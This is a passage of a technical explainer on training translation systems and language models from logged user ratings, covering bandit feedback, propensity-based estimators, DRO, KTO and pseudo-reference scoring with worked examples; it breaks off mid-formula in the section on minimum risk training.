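# Learning from logged user ratings: direct rewards, reference scoring and learned reward models

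## What does a log of user ratings tell a learning system, and what does it leave out?

Many deployed AI systems collect ratings from their users. A translation service may ask for one to five stars and a chatbot for a thumbs up or down, and the operator stores each rating with the input and output it belongs to. Learning from logged user ratings means using these records to train a better system. This appeals to operators because the ratings cost almost nothing, while professional translators charge for every sentence. However, users rated only the outputs they were shown, and they are no longer there to rate the different outputs a better system has to produce. Much of the early work on this problem for language systems was in machine translation, a good part of it at Heidelberg University. The same problem has since arisen with chatbots and other products built on large language models,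 which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text.

### What the log records

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) write the log as a set of triples (x, y, δ). The input x might be an English sentence, and the output y the Spanish translation that the system showed. The reward δ is the user's rating as a number between 0 and 1. The linear formula (stars − 1) / 4 converts ratings of one to five stars to this scale, so one star becomes 0, three stars 0.5 and five stars 1.

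In this literature, the system is a policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible output a probability for a given input. A translation system builds its output word by word, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The logging policy is the system that was running when users gave their ratings. The operator wants to replace it with a better policy but has only the logging policy's outputs to learn from.

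Researchers call this kind of information bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player who pulls one arm learns what that arm pays but nothing about the other arms. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, treats this as normal once a model is in use. A support system, for example, can record whether a customer reopened a ticket, but not what would have happened if it had handled the ticket differently. Some signals carry even less information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, uses the heart that users can put on a chatbot's reply as a yes-or-no reward. Hearts are rare, and a user who didn't leave one may have been annoyed by the reply or just in a hurry.

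In supervised data, each input comes with a reference, which is a correct output written by a person. Training raises the probability of the reference. Since the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, this lowers the total probability of all other outputs, and no one needs to rate them. A rating of 0.75 scores one output but doesn't show what a better output would look like.

In pairwise comparison, the other common kind of human feedback, a person sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Unlike a single rating, this compares alternatives directly, but it doesn't show whether both outputs were good or both were bad. The product also has to show two outputs, and people who came for one translation have little reason to read a second.

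Learning from logged ratings is hard because each input has so many possible outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues calculate in their 2020 overview that with a vocabulary of 30,000 words and an output of 100 words there are 30,000^100 possible sequences, a number with 448 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a system already trained on references gives them almost no probability. Even so, the sensible translations of a long sentence far outnumber the ratings any user will give.

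### Why the log contains so little variety

Operators of commercial translation systems mostly avoid showing users different translations of the same sentence to see which ones they like, because some users would get a translation that the system ranks lower. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, describe commercial systems as risk-averse for this reason. These systems show and log only the most probable translation, which is called deterministic logging.

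Under stochastic logging, the system would instead draw each output at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, and store the probability of the output it drew, called the propensity. Most theory about learning from logs relies on this kind of exploration, because outputs that the logging policy made likely are over-represented in the log, and the propensities allow a correction. With deterministic logging, every propensity is 1, so the propensities can't correct the imbalance. Lawrence and colleagues imagine a compromise in which the operator uses random outputs for a small share of traffic, reserved for evaluation, and logs the rest deterministically.

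Operators also tend to train systems offline, from the stored log. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) notes that updating a system while users wait would add delay, and that operators want to test a new version before customers see it. Offline learning is also safer, because some feedback is hostile or misleading and could make a live system worse. Kreutzer and colleagues cite Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting abusive messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

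Offline learning requires a counterfactual estimate of how well a different policy would have done on the logged inputs. This estimate can be used to evaluate a finished system or to train a new one. In both cases, it depends partly on ratings that users never gave.

### A log with two entries

A log of two ratings illustrates the gap, because each rating covers only the output the user saw. For input A, the system has three candidate outputs, a1, a2 and a3, with current probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It showed a1, and the user gave it 4 stars, which converts to 0.75. For input B, the candidates b1, b2 and b3 have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The system showed b1, and the user gave it 2 stars, or 0.25.

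| Input | Output | Current probability | Shown to a user | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.75 |
| A | a2 | 0.3 | no | missing |
| A | a3 | 0.2 | no | missing |
| B | b1 | 0.6 | yes | 0.25 |
| B | b2 | 0.3 | no | missing |
| B | b3 | 0.1 | no | missing |

Four of the six rewards are missing, and logging more visits will not supply them. The system always shows its most probable candidate, so the propensity of a1 is 1 even though the model gives it a probability of 0.5. Ten thousand more visits with input A would add ratings of a1 but none of a2.

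Suppose the operator wants to know the average reward this policy would earn if it sampled outputs with the probabilities in the table. For input A, a1 contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The other half of the probability lies on a2 and a3, which could add anything from 0 to 0.5, so the average for A is between 0.375 and 0.875. For B, the same calculation gives 0.15 to 0.55. Averaged over both inputs, the policy earns between about 0.26 and 0.71, and a range this wide is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep it.

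The log is also a poor guide to what should change. Two stars for b1 don't establish that the system should make b1 less probable, because b2 and b3 may be worse. Comparing b1's two stars with a1's four doesn't help much either, because they are translations of different sentences. B may be harder to translate, and b1 may be the best translation anyone could produce.

### Three ways to get a reward

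Any method that learns from such a log must handle the empty cells, even if it only ignores them. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) sets out three options. Its logs came from eBay, where users gave star ratings to machine-translated product titles and clicked on the titles in search results. The star ratings proved too unreliable to train on directly.

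The simplest option is the direct user reward. Each rating is rescaled and used as the reward for the output that received it, so a1 gets 0.75 and b1 gets 0.25. This assumes that the stars measure what the operator cares about. Unrated outputs such as a2 and b3 get no reward value, so how their probabilities change depends entirely on the training method, which must be able to work with a single reward per input.

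A reward scoring function fills the empty cells by formula. One version uses a well-rated output from the log as a stand-in for a human reference, called a pseudo-reference, and scores every other candidate by how closely it matches. In the small log, a1 might qualify, and a2 would then get a high reward because it shares most of its words with a1. But b1 has only two stars, too low for a pseudo-reference, so input B would be left out. Another version scores outputs against something the user typed. If a shopper searched in Spanish, for example, the query already contains some of the words that a good Spanish title should have. Both versions assume that outputs more similar to one logged text are better, so they give lower scores to correct translations that use different words.

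With an estimated reward, the operator trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating from the input and the output. The reward model can then assign a number to a2, b3 or any other sequence. This approach assumes that whatever made the rated outputs good or bad carries over to outputs that nobody rated. Two ratings are too few to support that assumption, and how many would be enough is an empirical question. The options can also be combined, since, as Kreutzer and colleagues note, one can train a reward model on the values of a scoring function instead of on users' stars.

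### BLEU, sentence BLEU and TER

Translation researchers use the same few formulas to score one text against another and to judge whether a trained system has improved. BLEU, from 2002, measures how many of the output's word sequences, from single words up to four in a row, also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. Researchers compute it over a whole test set and usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

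Recent results are mixed on whether metrics trained on human ratings have overtaken BLEU. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU was close to random at ranking translations from Spanish into Esperanto, while MetricX, a trained metric, agreed best with human judges. The 2025 WMT evaluation campaign, which used deliberately difficult texts, had the opposite result. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report an average agreement with human ratings of 0.657 for BLEU and 0.621 for that year's main MetricX entry. They call the strength of such simple metrics surprising and do not have a full explanation. BLEU is still usable, but a small gain in it is weak evidence of better translation.

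Sentence BLEU applies the same calculation to a single sentence, as a reward requires, but it is less reliable. A sentence often shares few or no sequences of three or more words with its single reference, and these low counts distort the score (Song, Cohn and Specia, 2013). The usual fix is smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares ways to do this.

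TER, the translation edit rate, is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length, so lower is better. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a whole phrase. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which the output begins "This week the Saudis denied" and the 13-word reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week". The output is also missing one later word, so it needs four edits and has a TER of 31%, although it is fluent and means nearly the same as the reference.

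### Missing, noisy and biased ratings

The ratings a system learns from can be missing, noisy or biased. These problems need different remedies, though it is easy to treat them all as poor data.

The empty cells in the table are missing ratings for outputs the system didn't show. Ratings are also missing for most of the outputs it did show, because users didn't rate them. According to Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, users often rate less than a few percent of interactions with deployed language models. More traffic brings more ratings of the outputs the system already shows, but none of a2 unless the operator starts to show it.

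Noise is the scatter among ratings of the same output. One user may give a translation three stars and the next five, since most sentences have several acceptable translations and people disagree about them. If ratings are too high as often as they are too low, averaging reduces the error, which typically falls with the square root of the number of ratings. When single ratings typically miss the right value by 0.2, an average of 25 will miss it by about 0.04. But averaging requires several ratings of the same thing, and on eBay only 34% of the rated titles had more than one. Training on a large log also reduces some of the noise, because it pools ratings of similar outputs.

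Averaging does not remove bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Kreutzer and colleagues list things besides the translation that might affect a product page's star rating: the photo, the product, the customer's satisfaction with the purchase, perhaps malice. They also could not tell how much the stars reflected accuracy and how much they reflected fluent Spanish. Suppose that a1 deserves 0.5 and that an attractive photo adds 0.25 to every user's rating. One user's rating is then 0.75, and so is the average of a thousand users, with a tiny margin of error around the wrong number. Who chooses to rate can also bias an average, because it includes only the interactions that users rated.

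Random errors do not always cancel, though. Yuan considers yes-or-no feedback that flips at random with probability f, as when a user presses the wrong button. If an output satisfies a share p of its users, the share of positive feedback approaches f + (1 − 2f)p as votes accumulate. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, that is 0.74, and more votes do not remove the bias. Although each slip is random, the average is biased because a satisfied user's slip can only lower the count. An operator who knows f can recover p, since (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. Even without this correction, the better output still has the higher share of positive feedback if f is below one half and the same for all outputs. The effect of the photo on the product page cannot be corrected this way, because nobody knows by how many stars it changed the ratings.

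## How can a system learn from the ratings alone?

A training method that uses direct user rewards must use one number per input to adjust the probabilities of all possible outputs. Statisticians have long had a way to do this for logs in which chance decided what each user saw. Methods for deterministic logs, in which chance played no part, start from that approach and try to fix the problems caused by the lack of randomness.

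### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose the logging policy draws its outputs at random and stores their propensities. Inverse propensity scoring estimates what a new policy would earn by reweighting the logged rewards:

estimate = mean over the log of δ × π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the new policy gives to the logged output, and μ(y|x) is the output's propensity. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to show an output, that output's rating counts double.

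For a given input x, the logging policy draws output y with probability μ(y|x), and the weight divides by that same probability. The average weighted reward is the sum over all outputs of μ × δ × π/μ, which simplifies to the sum of π × δ, the average reward the new policy would earn. The estimate is therefore unbiased. The figure from any one log may be too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero across logs. This requires μ to be above zero for every output the new policy might produce, because an output that could never enter the log drops out of the sum.

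For input A in the example log, suppose the system samples a1, a2 and a3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and users would give them four, five and two stars, or rewards of 0.75, 1 and 0.25. A new policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would earn 0.80 on average, but the logged rewards average only 0.725 because the old policy showed a2 less often. Multiplying the rewards by their weights of 0.4, 2 and 1 gives 0.3, 2.0 and 0.25, and the average over the log is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.80. However, one visit can now count as 2.0 although no reward is above 1. The weights can be much larger for outputs that the old policy rarely showed, so an estimate from a short log can be far off.

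### Deterministic propensity matching

Under deterministic logging, every stored propensity is 1, so the formula reduces to the average of each reward times the current probability of its logged output. Lawrence and colleagues named this deterministic propensity matching (DPM). On the example log, it gives (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.2625.

This number is no longer an unbiased estimate of anything useful, because the sum leaves out the outputs that the system never showed, which had a propensity of 0. Leaving them out has the same effect as giving each of them one star, so 0.2625 is also the bottom of the range of 0.26 to 0.71 that the log allowed for this policy. Kreutzer and colleagues cite proofs from 2008 and 2010 that learning from logs without exploration is impossible in general.

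DPM has a different problem as a training objective. Every logged output with a positive reward adds more to the total when it becomes more probable, so DPM reaches its maximum of 0.5 when a1 and b1 both have probability 1. Training therefore makes b1 more probable even though its user gave it two stars, but pushes it up less strongly than a1.

In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence and colleagues proved that this is a general defect. By their first theorem, if every logged reward is positive, inverse propensity scoring and DPM both reach their maximum when every logged output has probability 1. This is because raising an output's probability to 1 increases its term, δπ/μ, without changing the others. (This assumes that each input occurs only once in the log, since two outputs for the same input can't both have probability 1.) Random logging doesn't prevent the problem,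 because dividing by a propensity changes the size of a term but not its sign. An output with a reward of exactly 0 contributes nothing, so training ignores the worst outputs but still encourages bad ones that have small positive rewards.

### Self-normalisation and baselines

One fix is self-normalisation, which divides the DPM sum by the total probability of the logged outputs. The example log now gives (0.375 + 0.15) / (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.477. Raising b1 from 0.6 to 0.7 would lower this to 0.458, because b1's below-average reward would get more weight. Raising the probability of one logged output now reduces the relative weight of the others, even though they answer different inputs.

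The maximum is 0.75, and any policy that gives b1 a probability of zero and a1 a positive probability reaches it. If a1 has a probability of 0.1, the estimate is 0.075 / 0.1 = 0.75, although this policy would show the four-star translation only one time in ten. Lawrence and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, in general, the self-normalised estimate is at its maximum when at least one of the outputs with the highest reward in the log has a positive probability and all outputs with lower rewards have none. If a third input had received a five-star output, training could therefore raise the estimate by reducing a1's probability to zero too, even though a1 received four stars.

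The other repair is a baseline, a typical reward that the operator subtracts from every reward before training. The average in the example log is 0.5, and subtracting it turns the two rewards into +0.25 and −0.25. Training now raises the probability of a1 and lowers that of b1, and DPM reaches its maximum when these probabilities are 1 and 0. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a version that uses the running average of the rewards seen so far.

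The two repairs are similar, because self-normalisation acts as a baseline that moves during training. The gradient of the self-normalised estimate pushes each logged output in proportion to the output's probability times its reward minus the current estimate. At the start, the reward minus the estimate is 0.75 − 0.477 = +0.273 for a1 and 0.25 − 0.477 = −0.227 for b1. As b1 loses probability, the estimate rises towards 0.75 and the push on a1 shrinks to zero, which produces the second theorem's odd maximum.

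Both repairs also compare b1's rating with that of a different sentence, so they penalize b1 even if two stars is a good result for B.

Neither repair controls where the freed probability goes. When training takes 0.3 away from b1, that probability has to go to b2, b3 or some other output, and the log has no rating for any of them. If it goes to b2, and b2 is a translation users would give one star, the new system is worse than the old one even though its measured score has gone up. Lawrence and colleagues note that an operator can stop training early, when results on a separate validation set stop improving. This avoids the extreme states in the theorems but doesn't steer the freed probability. A doubly robust estimate does steer it, by adding a reward model's predictions for the unrated outputs.

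Despite these problems, training on deterministic logs often works. In simulations by Lawrence and colleagues, a German-English system trained on parliamentary, web and news text translated TED talks, and each translation's sentence BLEU against a human reference served as the user's rating. Self-normalised DPM raised test-set BLEU from 22.76 to 23.43, and on a French-English news task it raised BLEU by 0.94. When the researchers let the TED system sample its outputs and used the proper propensities, the gain with self-normalisation was 0.58, slightly smaller than the 0.67 without exploration. Tuning on the references themselves raised BLEU by 2.82.

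Their explanation is that varied inputs partly substitute for exploration. The system shows only one translation of each sentence, but it uses the same words and phrases in many sentences. When a phrase raises the ratings in some contexts and lowers them in others, the system can learn from the difference. This is a conjecture, and the simulated ratings had none of the noise of real ones, but it suggests that a system can learn more from logged ratings when they can be tied to parts of an output.

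### A parser for map questions

In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) tested this with people. Their system was a semantic parser, which translates a question into a formal query that a computer can run. The questions were about OpenStreetMap, a map database that volunteers maintain. A typical question is "How many hotels are there in Paris?", to which the database's answer is 951.

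Few users could rate either the query or the answer, because the query language is specialised and an answer such as the number of hotels in Paris is hard to check. The researchers wrote a program that turns each query into a short form with statements of up to eight types, such as which town the query searches, what kind of place it looks for and whether it asks for a number or a location. The user marks each statement "yes" or "no", and can hover over a map tag to read what it means. A script then matches the answers to the query's tokens, the word-like units from which the parser builds it, and gives each token a reward of 1 if its statement was right and 0 if it was wrong.

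The starting parser had learned from 2,000 questions paired with correct queries. Nine recruited users judged its queries for 995 further questions, with one user per query, as in a real log. They took 16.4 seconds per form on average and finished 728 forms in under ten seconds. Every statement was right on 531 forms.

With one reward for the whole query, the other 464 queries would all score 0 and the parser would learn nothing from them. Token rewards let it learn from the correct parts of these queries. The training objective adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each multiplied by its reward. *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) explains that training raises the probability of tokens marked right and ignores those marked wrong instead of penalizing them.

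Self-normalisation is awkward for a neural network because the denominator is computed over the whole log, while the network trains on small batches, here of 80 queries. Lawrence and Riezler therefore recompute the denominator only at intervals, with the parser's current parameters, and keep it fixed in between. This one-step-late normalisation, as they call it, takes little computation, but it changes what the normalisation does. A fixed denominator doesn't respond when an output becomes more probable, so it can't reverse an update that raises an output's probability. It only rescales the training steps, which shrink as the logged outputs become more probable on average. Losing that ability mattered less here than it would with star ratings, because the rewards were 0 or 1 and no badly rated output had a positive reward.

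The researchers also simulated a larger log by running the parser on 22,765 questions and giving each token a reward of 1 if it matched the token in the same position of the correct query. The table gives the parsers' F1 scores on a test set, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of all questions that a parser answers correctly with the share of its non-empty answers that are correct.

| Training method | Human log (995 queries) | Simulated log (22,765 queries) |
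|---|---|---|
| None (starting parser) | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Supervised training on the fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| DPM | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| DPM, one-step-late normalisation | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token rewards, one-step-late normalisation | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The best method gained 0.99 points on the human log and 6.96 on the simulated one. The paper's introduction gives the second gain as 7.45, but the scores in its results and the Lawrence and Riezler conference slides both give 6.96.

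On the simulated log, plain DPM did worse than simply keeping the perfect queries and treating them as supervised data. This may be because DPM multiplies each update by the output's current probability, so it learns slowly from a correct query to which the parser gave a low probability. Only the methods with token rewards beat the supervised baseline there. Normalisation contributed less. With token rewards, it added about half a point on the same log if the researchers recomputed the denominator during training, but made no difference if they computed it only once at the start.

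The corrected mistakes fit the idea that varied inputs replace exploration. Of the test questions that the parser trained on the human log newly got right, 90% had previously failed because of a wrong map tag. For "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", the old parser searched for land used for retail. A parser trained on the simulated or human log could learn the tag for florists from other questions where it appeared.

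Feedback from real people produced a gain of only one point, in a setting that favored the method. A program had generated most of the questions from templates, the users were recruits who filled in every form, and a map query is more clearly right or wrong than a translation. The larger gain came from a log 23 times the size, with feedback that an operator could produce only if they already had the correct queries.

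In translation, a counterpart to token rewards is to have users highlight the correct part of a translation instead of rating the whole, as Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018) proposed in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*. They had no such data, so they simulated it by marking the longest run of words that the output shared with a reference. On eBay's English-Spanish texts, the system scored 32.7 BLEU at the start, 35.6 after training on its own translations without feedback, 36.2 with the best sentence-level feedback and 38.8 with the simulated highlights. The highlights beat sentence-level feedback by 2.6 points there and by 0.7 on German-English news.

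Petrushkov and colleagues then introduced errors into the highlights and found that highlighting too few words did much less harm than highlighting the wrong ones. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unhighlighted had little effect. When a quarter of the highlighted words were wrong, the English-Spanish score fell to 37.2, and when half were wrong, the feedback did not help at all.

### Training language models on single ratings

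Chatbot users give a thumbs up to a whole reply, so language model developers mostly have no rewards for individual tokens. They also start from a model that already writes well, and want to improve its ratings without making it worse in other ways. The usual goal is therefore to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs. A larger τ keeps the new model closer to the old one.

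This problem has an exact solution. Writing π₀ for the starting model, which papers in this field call the reference model, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = τ × log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + V(x), with V(x) = τ × log Z(x)

The reward equals a scaled log-ratio of probabilities plus V(x), a term that depends only on the input. V(x) measures how well the starting model does on that input, with extra weight on its best outputs. Training should make an output more probable if its reward is above V(x) and less probable if it is below.

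But V(x) depends on the rewards of all outputs, including those with no rating in the log. If we keep assuming that a2 deserves five stars and a3 two, and also assume that b2 and b3 deserve one star each, then with τ set to 0.5, V is about 0.78 for input A and 0.16 for input B. The reward for the four-star a1 is slightly below V for input A, so its best probability is 0.47, down from 0.5. The reward for the two-star b1 is well above V for input B, so its probability should rise from 0.6 to 0.71. A single baseline of 0.5 for the whole log would wrongly raise the probability of a1 and lower that of b1.

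When two outputs for the same input have ratings, subtracting one equation from the other cancels V(x). This leaves the difference in rewards on one side and the difference in log-ratios on the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method for learning from pairs, relies on this. It puts the difference in log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output, and trains the language model to make the recorded preferences probable. With only one rated output, this subtraction isn't possible, so a method must learn V(x), replace it or make an assumption that removes it.

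#### Learning the missing term

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, chose to learn it. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains the language model together with a second network that predicts V(x) from the input. Both networks try to make the equation hold on the logged data, by minimising the square of

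r(x,y) − V(x) − τ × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

If the learned V for an input is 0.4 and the user's rating is 0.75, the error is positive, and training can reduce it by making the output more probable. The log-ratio limits this increase, because the error reaches zero once the output is probable enough.

V(x) resembles the baseline of ordinary reinforcement learning, but getting it wrong matters more. When a system trains on outputs it has just sampled from its own current probabilities, subtracting a number that depends only on the input has no effect on average. The probabilities of all outputs add up to one, so the changes caused by the subtraction cancel, and a badly chosen baseline only adds noise. The changes don't cancel when the outputs are logged from another policy. Richemond and colleagues show that dropping V(x), or getting it wrong, changes the direction of training.

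They also prove that the two networks together have a single best solution, the exact optimum, if the log covers every output the starting model could produce. A deterministic log covers as few outputs as possible, only one per input. With one rating per input, the error for a1 is already zero if V(A) is 0.75 and the language model stays as it is. The same is true for every input, so if the value network memorised the ratings, the language model would have nothing left to learn.

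In practice this doesn't happen, because the value network has to generalise. If inputs like B usually get low ratings, it predicts a low value for B, and b1's two stars may count as a success. This is better than using one baseline for every input. But while the language model is still close to its starting point, the value network is learning the average rating of the outputs that users saw. It can't distinguish sentences that are hard for any system from sentences that this system always translates badly, and in the second case its low predictions will reinforce translations that training should discourage.

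Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored replies. This was easier than learning from a real log because several replies in UltraFeedback can share a prompt. They trained T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and had another language model, PaLM 2, pick the better of two replies. DRO beat KTO, the main rival for single ratings, in 63.4% of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. Sharing a single value across each training batch lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%, so some of the advantage seems to come from a more flexible V.

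DRO also treats a whole reply as one action. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) criticises it for this, because feedback on the separate steps of a solution is then combined into one total that doesn't show which step each piece of feedback applied to. The imperfect queries in the map study were useful because of that position information.

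#### Replacing it with a reference point

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, which builds on the two psychologists' finding that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. The method needs only a label for each output, desirable or undesirable. It maximises σ(β(s − z)) for desirable outputs and σ(β(z − s)) for undesirable ones, where s is the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) and z is the reference point. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens out.

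In theory, z is the KL divergence between the current and the starting model. Measuring that would mean constantly sampling new outputs, so Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each input in a batch with the output that belongs to the next input, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. If the model becomes more likely to produce desirable-looking text whatever the input, z rises too, so the model gains nothing unless it makes an output more probable for the input it belongs to.

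All examples in a batch share the same z, so it can't replace V(x). Instead, z corrects for how far the model has drifted, and the label alone determines whether an output should become more or less likely. For star ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest treating outputs rated above some threshold as desirable and giving extreme ratings more weight. A threshold of three stars would push a1 up and b1 down, as the baseline did.

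Because σ flattens, a "desirable" output has almost no influence on training if the model already assigns it an extremely low probability. This helps with noisy logs, because such a mismatch can occur when the user presses the wrong button. However, it also discards examples that are correct but difficult.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on the UltraFeedback data solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% after DPO. With only one of the two outputs for each input, KTO still reached 50.0%. Removing the reference point lowered the score by about four percentage points. On the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO with one output per input had a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO, and used 72% less data, though the margins of error overlap.

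These experiments provide weaker evidence about user logs than they appear to, because their labels came from preference data. The researchers labeled the output that a person had preferred "desirable" and the other "undesirable". Even after they threw away one output of each pair, the label on the remaining one still recorded a comparison with an alternative for the same input. A user's thumbs up doesn't record such a comparison. KTO has since spread to other kinds of model, including language models that generate text by gradually filling in a whole passage, in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), but changing the architecture doesn't add this comparison to user ratings.

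#### Using one threshold for everything

*Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule that an output should become more probable when its reward exceeds V(x). The paper notes that V(x) cannot be computed and uses the median score of the whole dataset instead. Outputs that score at or above the median count as positive, and the rest count as negative. The method then trains the model as a classifier to separate the two groups by their log-ratios, giving more weight to scores far from the median.

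Bai and colleagues tested this on image and video generators, using other models to score the final outputs. On three sets of prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method did slightly better than a version of KTO on all five scoring models. Results were similar whether the threshold was the median or a cut that made 70% of the images positive, but they were clearly worse on several measures when only the top 30% counted as positive. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold may work badly when typical scores differ a lot between prompts. Translation logs are likely to have this problem, since a three-word product title and a long legal sentence aren't equally likely to get five stars.

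Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (2025) computes Z(x) exactly by replacing each reward with its rank among the rewards of the starting model's outputs, as a fraction between 0 and 1. These ranks are spread evenly, so Z(x) is τ × (exp(1/τ) − 1) for every input. But each output must be ranked against others for the same input, so someone has to score several outputs per input. A log with one rating per input doesn't have those scores.

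#### Plain positive and negative rewards

Some of this complexity may be unnecessary. Before introducing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues gave every preferred output a reward of +1 and every rejected output a reward of −1, then trained on the stored data with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. This is close to REINFORCE, the simplest such method, which changes each output's log-probability in proportion to its reward. PPO also limits how far a probability can move from its old value.

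That limit matters most for negative rewards. An output's probability can't rise above 1, but its logarithm can fall without end, so an unlimited downward push keeps moving probability to outputs nobody has rated. DPM avoids this by multiplying the push by the output's current probability, so the push weakens as the output becomes less likely. KTO's flattening and DRO's squared error also limit the push.

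The simple rewards matched DPO on six of seven models but did worse on the largest, which has 30 billion parameters. Training was also unstable and sensitive to its settings. The six ties are weaker evidence than they seem, because on models of up to 7 billion parameters no method did much better than ordinary supervised training. In this study too, the +1 and −1 rewards came from pairs.

### Learning while users respond

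All of these methods have to guess at V(x) and at where the freed probability will go because the log is finished before training begins. A system that keeps learning while people use it can collect ratings for the outputs that gain probability. Suppose that training lowers b1 from 0.6 to 0.3 and most of the difference goes to b2. Offline, b2 still has no rating. In a live system, b2 is now the most probable translation, so the next user with input B sees it, and the system soon learns if it deserves one star. This works even if the operator always shows the most probable output instead of sampling, although a2 would still get no rating as long as a1 stayed more probable.

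If the live system samples its outputs and trains on each batch of ratings before its probabilities have moved far, the choice of baseline also matters less, because pushes that depend only on the input cancel on average. A crude running average is then enough, so the operator doesn't need a network for V(x) or a threshold that suits every kind of input.

The drawback is that users see b2 before anyone knows it is bad. An operator can keep some of the benefit by working in rounds: train offline on the log, test the new system, release it, and collect a fresh log from the outputs it prefers. Each round fills in a few of the cells that previously had to be estimated, so learning is only as fast as the release schedule.

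## How can one logged answer or query be used to score other outputs?

Collecting a new log after every release is slow, and an operator may want to know sooner whether a2 is worth showing. A reward scoring function can immediately score a2, or any other output the system generates during training, by comparing it with a well-rated output or a user's query.

### Turning ratings into references

Kreutzer and colleagues call the basic method bandit-to-supervised conversion. The operator chooses a minimum rating and keeps the logged outputs that meet it as pseudo-references. On eBay, requiring an average of five stars left 40,064 of the 69,412 rated titles. The model is then trained on the remaining outputs as if a translator had written them, without using the ratings again.

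The simplest way to use pseudo-references is imitation, or ordinary supervised training on them. Alternatively, the new system generates several translations of each input, and each translation's reward is its sentence BLEU score against the pseudo-reference.

If a reference must have at least four stars, a1 is the reference for input A in the example log, and input B has none. Suppose a2 has a sentence BLEU of 0.6 against a1, and a3 has 0.1. The table shows these scores next to the stars that users gave a1 and, as before, would give a2 and a3.

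| Output | Stars | Score against a1 | Current probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 5 (never shown) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| a3 | 2 (never shown) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The conversion has raised a1's reward from 0.75 to 1, so a four-star translation now counts as perfect. Under Kreutzer and colleagues' guidelines for expert raters, a four-star translation had to contain all the information in the source but could have grammatical errors. If a1 has such an error and a2 corrects it, the correction lowers a2's score.

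The filter also discards the information in the low ratings, so the training data no longer records that a user disliked b1, or whether b1 had one star or three. Raising the minimum to five stars would give cleaner references, but in this small log it would also remove a1 and leave nothing to train on.

### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training is a common way to learn from scores like these. Statistical translation systems had long used it when Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to neural ones. "Risk" is the average penalty of the system's outputs. With rewards instead of penalties, training maximises

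expected reward = Σ q(y|x) × score(y)

where the sum runs over a sample of outputs for input x, and

q(y|x) = π(y|x)^α / Σ π(y′|x)^α

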